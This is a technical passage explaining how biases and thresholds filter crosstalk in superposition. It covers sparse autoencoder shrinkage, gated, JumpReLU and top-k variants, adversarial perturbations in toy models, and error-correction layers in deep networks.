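The same problem returned in sparse autoencoders. The encoder turns a model's activation vector into strengths for a large set of learned features, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each scaled by its strength. A standard training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty keeps most features at zero, but it also shrinks the strengths of the rest.

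This shrinkage comes from the optimisation problem that gave the soft threshold earlier, which penalises each unit of output equally. It occurs even without crosstalk or a bias. With this loss, the autoencoder subtracts λ/2 from every activation above λ/2 and sets the rest to zero. Wright and Sharkey (2024) call this feature suppression in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*.

The penalty and the bias can produce the same soft threshold, but shrinkage has a different cause in each case. In the toy model, it is a side effect of using the bias to remove crosstalk, and training on squared error raises the gain to compensate. In the penalised autoencoder, a larger gain would increase the penalty. Training usually keeps the decoder's directions at a fixed length, so the network can't reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and directions longer.

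Wright and Sharkey trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 dimensions. In all but the last layer, the reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original vectors. They then froze the encoder, removed the sparsity penalty and trained a separate scaling factor for each feature. This reduced the squared error by 6% and reversed 16% of the increase in perplexity caused by replacing the original vectors with the reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

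Retraining the encoder made many more features active on each input, even when only its biases and the scaling factors could change. The penalty had apparently kept the biases low, which kept the cutoff high. Without it, training on squared error favoured a lower cutoff, as in the toy model.

The theory predicts that the penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature, regardless of its strength or frequency. As predicted, the average correction after fine-tuning was almost uncorrelated with the logarithm of a feature's strength (−0.08). But the correction's correlation with the logarithm of the feature's frequency was 0.57, which the theory doesn't explain. Wright and Sharkey conclude that suppression mainly affects features that are frequent but weak.

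They distinguish this from regression dilution, in which noise in an input makes a regression learn too small a coefficient. Crosstalk in the encoder's readings could make the coefficient too small even without a penalty, and scaling up the decoder would not remove that noise.

### Separate rules for selection and strength

A gated autoencoder uses one bias to decide whether a feature is active and another to calculate its strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same encoder direction for both calculations, but rescale the reading by a learned factor when calculating strength. The gate opens if the original reading plus the gate's bias is positive. The strength is the ReLU of the rescaled reading plus the second bias. The gate can therefore have a high cutoff without subtracting anything from the strength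 of the features it lets through.

An open-or-shut gate has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the reconstruction error cannot train it directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's value before thresholding. Since the penalty alone would shut every gate, they also train these positive values to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate's values may still shrink, but this does not shrink the reported strengths. The extra reconstruction increases the compute per training step by 50%.

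Shrinkage can be measured as the single factor by which the reconstructions should be rescaled. This is fairer than comparing lengths, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input on average even when it is unbiased. Gated autoencoders needed almost no rescaling, while ordinary autoencoders' reconstructions were too small, especially with a strong penalty. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders typically needed half as many active features for a comparable effect on the language model's predictions. The ordinary autoencoders had 50% more features in total, to equalise the training compute.

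Correcting the strengths explains only a small part of this improvement. In one test, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and trained only a new scale and bias for the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated autoencoder. They attribute the rest of the improvement to better encoder and decoder directions.

A gated autoencoder with shared encoder directions is equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU, a one-sided hard threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, trains this function directly, with a separate cutoff for each feature. It replaces the L1 penalty with a penalty of λ for each active feature, regardless of how strongly the feature activates.

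A fixed penalty λ for each active feature can remove weak activations without shrinking strong ones. For a single feature with a direction of length one and no crosstalk, deleting an activation of strength v adds v² to the squared error and removes the penalty λ, so the best cutoff is √λ. With λ = 0.25, the autoencoder deletes activations below 0.5 and reproduces an activation of 1 correctly. An L1 penalty needs λ = 1 for the same cutoff, and it shrinks an activation of 1 to 0.5.

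On any one input, moving the cutoff slightly almost never changes which features are active, so the loss has no usable gradient. But the loss averaged over many inputs does change smoothly, because some readings always lie close to the cutoff. The training method estimates the gradient of this average from readings in a narrow window around the cutoff. The cutoff moves down if deleting the activations in this window would add more than λ to the squared error on average, and up if it would add less. A wider window makes the estimate less noisy but more biased.

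Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU autoencoders with about 131,000 features at three layers of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. At the same average number of active features, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions consistently harmed its predictions less than using reconstructions from gated autoencoders. JumpReLU did as well as or slightly better than top-k selection. The researchers describe it as a mild improvement over existing methods. JumpReLU autoencoders also had more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated ones did. These features were often harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

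### Keeping a fixed number of activations

Top-k selection keeps the K largest values on each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no learned cutoff or penalty. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) uses this rule and passes gradients only through the values it keeps. The cutoff is the (K + 1)th largest value, which changes from input to input and rises when many features are strongly active. The rule deletes some features when more than K are present, and it may fill the remaining places with crosstalk when there are fewer.

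*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* relaxes this by fixing the total number of active features over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, the method consistently reconstructed activations better than ordinary top-k selection and about as well as JumpReLU.

Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested whether top-k selection avoids shrinkage. They held the decoder fixed and searched for activation strengths that improved the reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the improved strengths tended to be higher than the original ones. With top-k selection, the changes were smaller and went in both directions. The squared error fell noticeably for both types, so the top-k strengths were also inaccurate, though not consistently too low. Improving the strengths closed only part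 of the gap between the two types, as in the experiment with gated autoencoders.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test while letting only the already active features change, and found the same difference. It warns that an L1 autoencoder's low activations can mislead anyone who ranks features by strength or sets a fixed threshold for an alert.

### The limit on decoders that read one feature at a time

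A hard threshold leaves the crosstalk in the readings it keeps. If a feature at strength 0.5 receives crosstalk of 0.1, the output is 0.6. Cowsik and colleagues proved a lower bound on the loss that comes from this error.

Suppose an ideal decoder knows which features are active and only has to estimate each one's strength from its own reading, x + η. The best estimate is the average of the strengths that could have produced the reading, weighted by how likely each is given that reading. Crosstalk makes strengths within about σ of the reading plausible, so even this estimate has an expected squared error of at least a constant times σ². Since each feature is active with probability p, the error per feature is at least a constant times pσ², which is proportional to p²n/d. The bound therefore also covers gating and top-k selection, which only choose which readings to keep.

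Cowsik and colleagues conclude that such changes can improve on the ReLU by at most a constant factor, although their upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor, so the improvement could be slightly larger. When crosstalk is weak, the earlier formulas put the ReLU's error at about 2.8 times that of the ideal decoder for features that are active on one input in 200, with strengths uniform from zero. For features active on one input in a million, the ratio is about six. The possible improvement is therefore limited at any realistic level of sparsity, but it grows slowly as features become rarer.

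The larger gains in sparse autoencoders are compatible with this limit because they come from a different kind of comparison. Cowsik and colleagues compare decoders of the same stored features, all trained on squared error alone. In the sparse autoencoder comparison, an L1 penalty also handicapped the ordinary autoencoders, and the gated ones learned better directions. The gain was also measured differently, as a halving of the number of active features at equal performance rather than a halving of the error.

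### Decoders that work in several steps

A decoder can get past the limit by combining readings. In the example with A, B and C, only A's contribution to the stored vector hides the weak feature. A has the strongest reading, 0.98. If the decoder subtracts 0.98 times A's direction from the vector and reads what is left, the new readings are 0.198 for B and 0.003 for C.

If the decoder has identified the right features, it can find their exact strengths by solving linear equations, a step called debiasing. Fifty random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so only one combination of strengths reproduces the stored vector. Debiasing corrects for both the amount subtracted by the bias and the crosstalk. It doesn't bring back deleted features, and leaving them out distorts the estimates of the others.

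Iterative soft thresholding can also correct which features are selected. It starts with all strengths at zero and repeats three steps: subtract the current reconstruction from the input, add a multiple of each feature's reading of the remainder to its strength, and apply a soft threshold. With a multiple of one, the first round is equivalent to a ReLU layer with a negative bias. Later rounds can remove false positives and recover weak features.

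Basis pursuit (the search for the smallest total activation) also has a stronger classical guarantee than thresholding. According to the *Convolutional Sparse Coding* analysis, it recovers every activation exactly whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ), regardless of the ratio of the weakest activation to the strongest. With uniform overlaps of 0.03, this guarantees recovery of up to 17 active features of any strength, compared with two for thresholding when strengths differ by a factor of ten.

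In their work on gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced trained encoders with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects features step by step. Gradient pursuit outperformed the trained encoders, but by less for gated autoencoders than for ordinary ones. When both used gradient pursuit, the best gated dictionary of features was only marginally better than the best ordinary one, so much of the gated autoencoder's advantage probably lies in its encoder.

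A more accurate decoder isn't necessarily a better tool for understanding a language model, though. The model's layers read features with simple linear maps and activation functions, so the model may be unable to use a feature that only an iterative search can find. On this view, a plain encoder's weakness is useful because it limits the encoder to features the model could plausibly read. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard this as an important open question.

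### What weak autoencoder activations mean

In the toy model, we can calculate the probability that a weak reading is genuine. The table uses the example with 1,000 dimensions, where σ is about 0.245 and each feature is active on one input in 200.

| Reading | In standard deviations of crosstalk | Probability that the feature is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.74 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 0.86 | 3.5 | 41% |
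| 0.98 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 1.10 | 4.5 | 97% |

The best soft threshold for squared error is about 0.61, so nearly all the weakest nonzero outputs are crosstalk. But readings become almost certainly genuine before they reach twice that threshold. The level at which activations become trustworthy depends on the size of the crosstalk and how often the feature is active, so a single level for all features would be too strict for common features and too lenient for rare ones.

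We can't do this calculation for a language model because nobody knows its true features, and the indirect evidence is thin. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to have many features with very low activations, which add to the count of active features but contribute little to the reconstruction. They suggest that deleting these might close some of the gap to gated autoencoders, though the effect on interpretability is unclear. A small contribution to the reconstruction doesn't prove that an activation is crosstalk, since a genuine weak feature would also contribute little.

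Interpretability studies rarely examine weak activations separately. Human raters of gated autoencoders concentrated on the inputs that activated a feature most strongly. In the JumpReLU study, raters saw examples from the whole range of activations but gave each feature a single rating. A feature can therefore get a good rating even if its weak activations are mostly noise.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts before and after combining a noun with an adjective. Some features were active on the original prompt but not on the combined one. In an automated test of how well a description of each feature predicts where it fires, these lost features tended to score lowest, but the difference was weak. This is only slight evidence that weak activations are less meaningful, because a feature can disappear for reasons other than a low initial activation.

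Researchers often measure a feature's causal importance by ablation, removing the feature and recording the effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this can favour the wrong features. In some models, one direction accounts for so much of the activation vector that removing the features that reconstruct it has a large effect, even though these features vary between training runs. Reconstructing this direction accurately can also hide large errors in the rest of the vector. A low rank by ablation, or a small effect on total error, is therefore poor evidence that a weak feature is unimportant.

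A feature that is strongly present can also activate weakly. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. A text about algebra should activate both, but the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the mathematics direction to its algebra feature. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on algebra texts. *A is for Absorption* documents such gaps and traces them to the pressure for sparsity. In small models with known features, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that the absorption can be partial. If the relative strengths of the two features vary, the general one sometimes activates weakly instead of staying inactive. Lowering the cutoff would not restore its full strength, because the autoencoder has assigned part of it to the more specific feature.

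## When a fixed cutoff fails

A bias is fixed after training, but the crosstalk it has to remove varies with the input. Setting the best cutoff at about 2.5 standard deviations assumes that all inputs have about the same number of active features, that the layer has room for every feature, that features activate independently, and that nobody chose the input to cause errors.

### Busy and quiet inputs

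Crosstalk on an input grows with the square root of the number of features active on it. The running example has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 50 active on average and strengths uniform between 0 and 2. The table shows the results of applying a filter with a cutoff of 0.61 and a gain of 1.5 to three inputs.

| Active features | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Cutoff, in standard deviations | False positives | Squared error from false positives | Squared error if every output were zero |
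|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.12 | 5.1 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 63 | 1.7 | 67 |
| 200 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 1,040 | 230 | 267 |

With four times the usual number of active features, the false positives alone add nearly as much error as storing nothing would. The quiet input produces almost no false positives, but the filter still deletes about 31% of its genuine activations, as it does on the other two inputs. Much of that loss is unnecessary, because a network trained only on inputs with about 12 active features would learn a cutoff near 0.33 and delete about half as many.

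Inputs with 200 active features practically never occur unless features tend to switch on together. Guo and colleagues worked out what modest variation in the number of active features costs. If s² is the variance of that number, their correction simplifies to one extra term in the error per feature:

L ≈ σ² · { (1 + β²)·Q(β) − β·φ(β) + p·(1 + ρβ²) + (s²/k²)·[¼β·φ(β) + p] }

Here σ is the crosstalk on an input with the average number of active features. The part with φ(β) comes from false positives, because inputs with many active features add more of them than inputs with few active features avoid. The part with p comes from the readings of active features. An input with more active features has more crosstalk and also more of these readings for it to disturb.

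For independent features, the extra term raises the error by only about 3% in the running example. If the standard deviation is half the mean, or 25 features, the error rises by about a third with the old bias. Changing the bias from about −2.4σ to the new optimum of about −2.7σ reduces that increase to a little under 30%. The best cutoff is therefore higher when the number of active features varies more, because the error it prevents on inputs with many active features outweighs the extra signal lost on every input.

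The error of the trained networks mentioned earlier rose roughly in proportion to s² when s² was small, which fits this correction. For each input, Guo and colleagues first drew the number of active features and then chose at random which ones they were. The number therefore varied between inputs, but no particular group of features was especially likely to be active together. Unlike the cutoff in top-k selection, a constant bias can't adjust to this variation.

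### Layers with too few dimensions

In a narrow layer, crosstalk can become so large that the best network leaves some features out. Suppose it stores r of the n features. Only about rk/n of the stored features are then active at once, so there is less crosstalk for each of them. Inserting this into the loss formula for large β gives the average error per feature:

L ≈ (r/n)² · 2·var·(k²/(nd))·ln(n/k) + (1 − r/n) · (k/n)·(var + v̄²)

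The first part is the error on stored features and the second is the error on dropped ones. The best r grows in proportion to d and reaches n at the critical width

d* = 4ρ · k·ln(n/k)

For strengths uniform between 0 and 2, ρ is 1/4, so with n = 10,000 and k = 50 the critical width is 50·ln(200) ≈ 265. At this width, dropping features starts to reduce the total error even though a stored feature has only half the error of a dropped one, because each stored feature also adds crosstalk to all the others.

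When the network drops a feature, it misses every activation of that feature, but the feature causes no false positives if its bias is negative, as it usually is after training. Under the formula, a network with 130 dimensions stores about half the features, which halves the variance of the crosstalk affecting those that remain.

Guo and colleagues trained networks with the same n and k. The narrow ones stored some features and dropped others, as described earlier, even though all features were equally frequent and important. The wide ones stored every feature, and their reported results start at 350 dimensions. That is compatible with the predicted 265 but doesn't test it precisely, since Guo and colleagues mapped the trend and did not try to locate the transition exactly. When they varied k, the critical widths lined up after division by k·ln(n/k).

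Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, because opposite pairs cost so little when features are rare.

The factor in front of k·ln(n/k) is less reliable. In the formula, the critical width is zero when all active features have the same strength, and it rises as strengths become more varied. In trained networks with 16 active features on average, it fell instead. Guo and colleagues reproduced this fall by minimising their full approximation numerically, and they attribute the short formula's failure mainly to the nonlinearity of the loss.

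In the running example, σ is about 0.5 at 265 dimensions, so a cutoff of 2.4σ would delete 60% of the genuine activations. The formula's derivation assumes that few activations lie near the cutoff, so the formula is least accurate at about the width it is meant to predict.

The formula also assumes that all features are equally frequent and that the number of active features is nearly constant. Trained networks needed more dimensions to store every feature when some were rarer than others, because the rare ones were stored last. They also needed more when the number of active features varied.

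### Features that occur together

So far crosstalk has carried no information about the feature it disturbs, but in real data it often does. A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so a positive overlap between the two features' directions raises the reading for "Christmas" on exactly the inputs where Christmas is more likely to be present.

The simplest case is two words that always appear together, stored in one dimension. If both have the same direction, with a squared length of ½, each reading is ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is 1 when both words are present and 0 when both are absent. Each word's own gain is only ½, but its overlap with the other word supplies the other half of the signal, so no bias is needed.

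Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. If the features vary together so closely that all their variation fits into d dimensions, the best linear network reproduces every feature exactly, and the crosstalk in the reading of feature i equals (1 − g)xᵢ. This crosstalk is proportional to the signal, so it vanishes when the feature is absent, and a cutoff could only add error.

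Real data fit into d dimensions only approximately. Suppose one of the two words now sometimes appears alone. Both readings are then ½, which is a false positive for the absent word and half the correct reading for the present one. Doubling the squared length of the directions and adding a bias of −1 removes the false positive and still gives the right answer when both words appear. But it also sets the present word's reading to zero when it appears alone, so the network detects a word only when the other is present too.

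Prieto and colleagues found this behaviour in toy models trained on text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network computed the usual ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

"Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network hardly reconstructed such a word when it was the only one in the input, but explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When the same surroundings appeared without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the resulting false positive.

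A uniform cutoff deletes weak features. When features are correlated, it also deletes unexpected ones, even at full strength, so the network reconstructs words poorly outside their usual context. "Christmas" on its own came out at about 0.2 instead of 1, and the network couldn't reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, outside passages about the weather.

How much a network relies on helpful overlap depends on its width and training. In an experiment with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs and let the ReLU remove the crosstalk. On the text data, related words clustered strongly with 200 dimensions and less with 800, but the clusters came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They attribute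 this to the size of the weights, since filtering needs a squared length of about one for each stored feature, while the linear solution needs a total of only d, the number of dimensions.

Many words still depended on filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words to the required accuracy (half of their variance), and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. The same word can depend on both mechanisms, as "Beatles" does. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when one mechanism dominates. Their inputs also record only whether words are present, which is much simpler than what a language model represents.

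Correlation between features makes the average crosstalk depend on the topic. A fixed bias can cancel the average over all inputs, but not the much higher average that a word's feature receives when the word is absent from a passage about its subject. Such passages require a larger margin than the total variance of the crosstalk suggests. Features that rarely occur together are easier to handle because, as Shi and colleagues point out, they can take opposite directions with little interference.

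### Inputs chosen to defeat the filter

The arguments so far assume that crosstalk partly cancels, but an adversary can prevent this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an adversary can create a false reading of one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it, choosing the changes so that their contributions all have the same sign. Together, these contributions overcome a bias that would filter out any one of them.

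Suppose an adversary targets an absent feature in the running example and may change the input by a tenth of its typical length, or about 0.82. Activations can't be negative, so the adversary uses the roughly 5,000 features that overlap positively with the target and raises each in proportion to its overlap. A typical change is about 0.01 and adds about 0.0003 to the target's reading before the gain. Together, the changes add 1.73, nearly three times the cutoff of 0.61. The network then outputs about 1.7 for the absent feature, close to the largest strength a feature can have when it is present. Random changes with the same total length would typically move the reading by about 0.02.

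The same method can erase active features. If the adversary uses the features with negative overlaps, the target's reading falls by 1.73. An active target would then need a strength above 2.34 to stay over the cutoff, but no feature is stronger than 2.

Raising the cutoff is a poor defence, because blocking the false positive would take a cutoff of at least 1.73, which would delete about 87% of genuine activations on ordinary inputs. The guarantee for every input with up to about √d active features doesn't apply, because the attack makes thousands of features slightly active. The attack also gets stronger as the number of stored features n grows, roughly as √(n/d), whereas ordinary crosstalk hardly depends on n.

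The sparse-coding guarantee for thresholding can account for a disturbance of the stored vector. In the *Convolutional Sparse Coding* analysis, a disturbance of length ε lowers the permitted number of active features by ε/(μ·x_max), where μ is again the largest overlap. With overlaps of 0.03 and all strengths equal to 1, the guarantee falls from 17 active features to 13 at ε = 0.1 and disappears at ε = 0.5. A better decoder cannot remove the disturbance completely. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (2009) notes that against adversarial noise, even an estimator that already knows which features are active can guarantee only an error of the same order as the noise.

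Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in their toy model. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a stronger attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it may occur because each feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other, and negatively, so there are no small positive contributions to add up.

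The vulnerability comes from the overlaps, so even a network without a filter can have it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained networks with no ReLU or bias to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. They derived the most effective perturbation, which changes each input according to how its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions. Attacks found by gradient search matched it closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Shi and colleagues add that when the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

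Since raising the cutoff has such large drawbacks, the remaining defence is to reduce the overlaps. Adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data, does this in toy models. Gorton and Lewis found that it lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) reached a similar result earlier in *Feature Purification*, a theoretical study of ReLU networks. They showed that ordinary training can build up small, dense mixtures in the hidden weights, which attacks exploit, and that adversarial training removes them.

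Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) studied which features a toy model drops. The networks again had 100 features and 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 10% to 22% of inputs. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four levels of sparsity. Elimadi then multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two sparsest settings.

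This shows that weak features are lost first, though the test made that outcome likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, which the strong features determine. That is roughly 1, about five times the maximum strength of a weak feature, so an attack could overwhelm any of the 70 weak features. This dataset therefore can't separate a feature's robustness to attack from its strength.

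Elimadi also reports that a kept feature's overlaps with the other features tended to add up to nearly −1, and interprets this as a preference for opposite pairs. But any set of unit-length directions that sum to zero gives the same total, whether or not they form opposite pairs. The networks have biases, but Elimadi reports only direction lengths, overlaps and the number of dropped features, so it is unknown whether adversarial training also raises the cutoffs of the features it keeps.

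Evidence from larger networks is indirect, because nobody can count their features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, an image classifier, and reconstructed its activations more accurately when the classifier had been adversarially trained, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues point to a conflicting result from Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over an autoencoder's features. By that measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number, mainly on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity.

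## Noise removal in multi-layer networks and language models

In a deep network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so any error that gets past the filter enters the next computation.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose each layer only passes features on. It reads all 10,000 features, ten of which are active at strength 1, applies a bias and a ReLU, and stores the outputs along new random directions in 1,000 dimensions. In the first layer, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.1. With zero bias, about 5,000 false positives enter the second layer and add more crosstalk. The standard deviation rises to about 0.25 in the second layer and 0.6 in the third, and by the fourth it exceeds the signal.

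A cutoff of 0.5 prevents this, because only about one input in 350 produces a false positive in the first layer. But the errors on active features still grow. The network needs a gain of 2 to restore the 0.5 that the cutoff subtracts, and this doubles the crosstalk on active features to 0.2. The second layer adds new crosstalk and doubles the total again, to about 0.45. In the third layer, about one active feature in seven falls below the cutoff. A hard threshold would pass errors on without doubling them, but they would still grow roughly with the square root of the number of layers.

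To remove the errors on active features as well, the output has to be flat near 1 as well as near 0. Two ReLUs with negative biases can do this for a reading r:

step(r) = 3·ReLU(r − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(r − 2/3)

The output starts to rise at r = 1/3 and stops at r = 2/3, where the second ReLU begins to cancel any further increase. Readings up to 1/3 therefore become exactly 0, and readings of 2/3 or more become exactly 1. This removes crosstalk of up to 1/3 in either direction, along with the shrinkage that a single negative bias causes. It works only for on/off features, because strengths of 0.7 and 1 both come out as 1.

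### An error-correction layer with few neurons

Giving each feature its own pair of ReLUs would take 20,000 neurons for 10,000 features, far more than the number of dimensions, d. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that cleans all n features with a number of neurons proportional to d. The layer's input is a vector that stores on/off features, at most k of them active, and each feature's reading is within ε of the correct 0 or 1.

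The layer has d units, and each feature is connected to a random set of about √(d/k) of them, with a random sign for each connection. With d = 10,000 and k = 4 active features, each feature gets about 50 units. The layer reads every feature and adds each reading to that feature's units, using the sign of each connection. Without reading errors, each unit's total would be a whole number. It would usually be 0, sometimes 1 or −1, and rarely larger in magnitude, if several active features share the unit.

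The reading errors move these totals away from whole numbers. A staircase version of the step function corrects this by rounding each total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, provided that the error is below 1/3. Each staircase consists of eight ReLUs, four acting on the total and four on its negative, with cutoffs at 1/3, 2/3, 4/3 and 5/3, so all the biases are negative. Together, the ReLUs remove the noise from a unit that many features share, without first separating those features.

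The next layer reads a feature by averaging its units, accounting for their signs. Other active features typically share about one of a feature's √(d/k) units, which leaves an error of about √(k/d) in this average, the usual size of crosstalk in a layer of this width. The correction therefore replaces the accumulated error with a fresh error of a fixed size, but doesn't eliminate crosstalk.

How much noise the layer tolerates depends on how many features share a unit. On average n/√(dk) features do, and their reading errors have random signs in the total, so the total error is about

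ε·√(n/√(dk))

This has to stay below 1/3. Hänni and colleagues' theorem requires the crosstalk ε to be at most of order d^(1/4)/(n^(1/2)·k^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors. With few active features, ordinary crosstalk of about 1/√d meets this condition if n is at most about d^1.5.

At realistic widths, the constants matter more than these exponents. If the example layer with 10,000 dimensions stores 100,000 features, about 500 of them share each unit. Ordinary crosstalk produces reading errors of about 0.02, and 500 such errors with random signs add up to about 0.45, which is too much for the rounding to remove. If the errors are independent and there are still ten features per dimension, the layer needs about eight million dimensions for the noise to fall to a quarter of the limit. The construction proves that error correction is possible in superposition, but it isn't a realistic design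 for a language model.

Hänni and colleagues alternate these correction layers with layers that compute logical ANDs of features, the pair-detection task from earlier. The correction layers limit error that could otherwise grow exponentially with depth. They allow a network of width d to carry out logical computations on roughly d^1.5 sparse features for any number of steps polynomial in the number of features.

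Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead use a network that computes its outputs exactly. It needs on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers to compute the ANDs of m′ chosen pairs. Because the outputs contain no error, many such networks can run in sequence without a separate correction layer.

Some computations in superposition work without negative biases. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights and zero biases, a linear readout can recover the AND of any two features with a small error. The readout averages over many neurons, so their errors partly cancel. So being able to read a feature from a trained network doesn't show that the network filters crosstalk, or even that it uses the feature.

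### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

These proofs don't show whether training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a small test in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Each input is usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The network could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest, which would give an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network's error was lower, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

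Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to crosstalk in the network's design. The original network stores its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection adds this stored vector to the neurons' output. The target for each input x is x + ReLU(x). The residual connection supplies x, but because the directions overlap slightly, it also adds crosstalk from the other inputs. The neurons must therefore both compute the ReLUs and cancel this crosstalk.

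The network's low error comes from cancelling the crosstalk. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the crosstalk from the training targets, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. A network trained with the crosstalk returned to that level as soon as they continued training it without the crosstalk. Adding random mixing between inputs to the targets produced a similar advantage, which grew with the mixing strength until the typical weight was about 0.03, which is also the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

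The explanation is still incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand using only the mixing weights. It also beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network.

In a later paper, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the new network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the others. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers, so the three are more a series of corrections than a dispute between rival groups.

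Raising the exponent in the loss function reduces the penalty for crosstalk relative to the penalty for dropping features. A hundred errors of 0.1 add as much to the loss as one error of 1 under squared error, but only a hundredth as much under the fourth power. The network can therefore tolerate many small false readings to avoid a few large omissions. A filter is also less valuable, because the small false readings it removes add little to the loss.

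Neither version of the network has any biases. In the network trained with the fourth power, each input strongly excites five to seven neurons, with an average weight of 0.34, and slightly inhibits the others, with an average weight of −0.02. Each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 inputs. When one input is positive, the ReLU sets the neurons that the input inhibits to zero.

The small negative weights act somewhat like a bias that depends on the input. Suppose one input has strength 1, and a weaker input with strength a excites a neuron outside the first input's group. With the average weights, that neuron receives 0.34a − 0.02, so it responds only if a is above about 0.06. If the first input is half as strong, this cutoff also halves, which wouldn't happen with a constant bias. However, a negative input reverses the effect and slightly excites the neurons outside its group, so these weights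 don't provide a general filter.

The output stage has neither a ReLU nor a bias, so it can't set false readings to zero. Instead, the network scales all its outputs down to about 81% of their correct values. This weakens both the leakage between inputs that share neurons and the genuine signals, much as the reduced gain does in the toy model without a bias.

Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with squared error on dense inputs compute about half of the functions well and give the rest a positive output weight from every neuron. Together, these weights produce an offset close to the average value of those remaining functions. A network without bias parameters can therefore approximate a positive bias if enough of its neurons are active on most inputs. This works poorly on sparse inputs, and in the later paper the offset lowered the baseline error by only about 7%.

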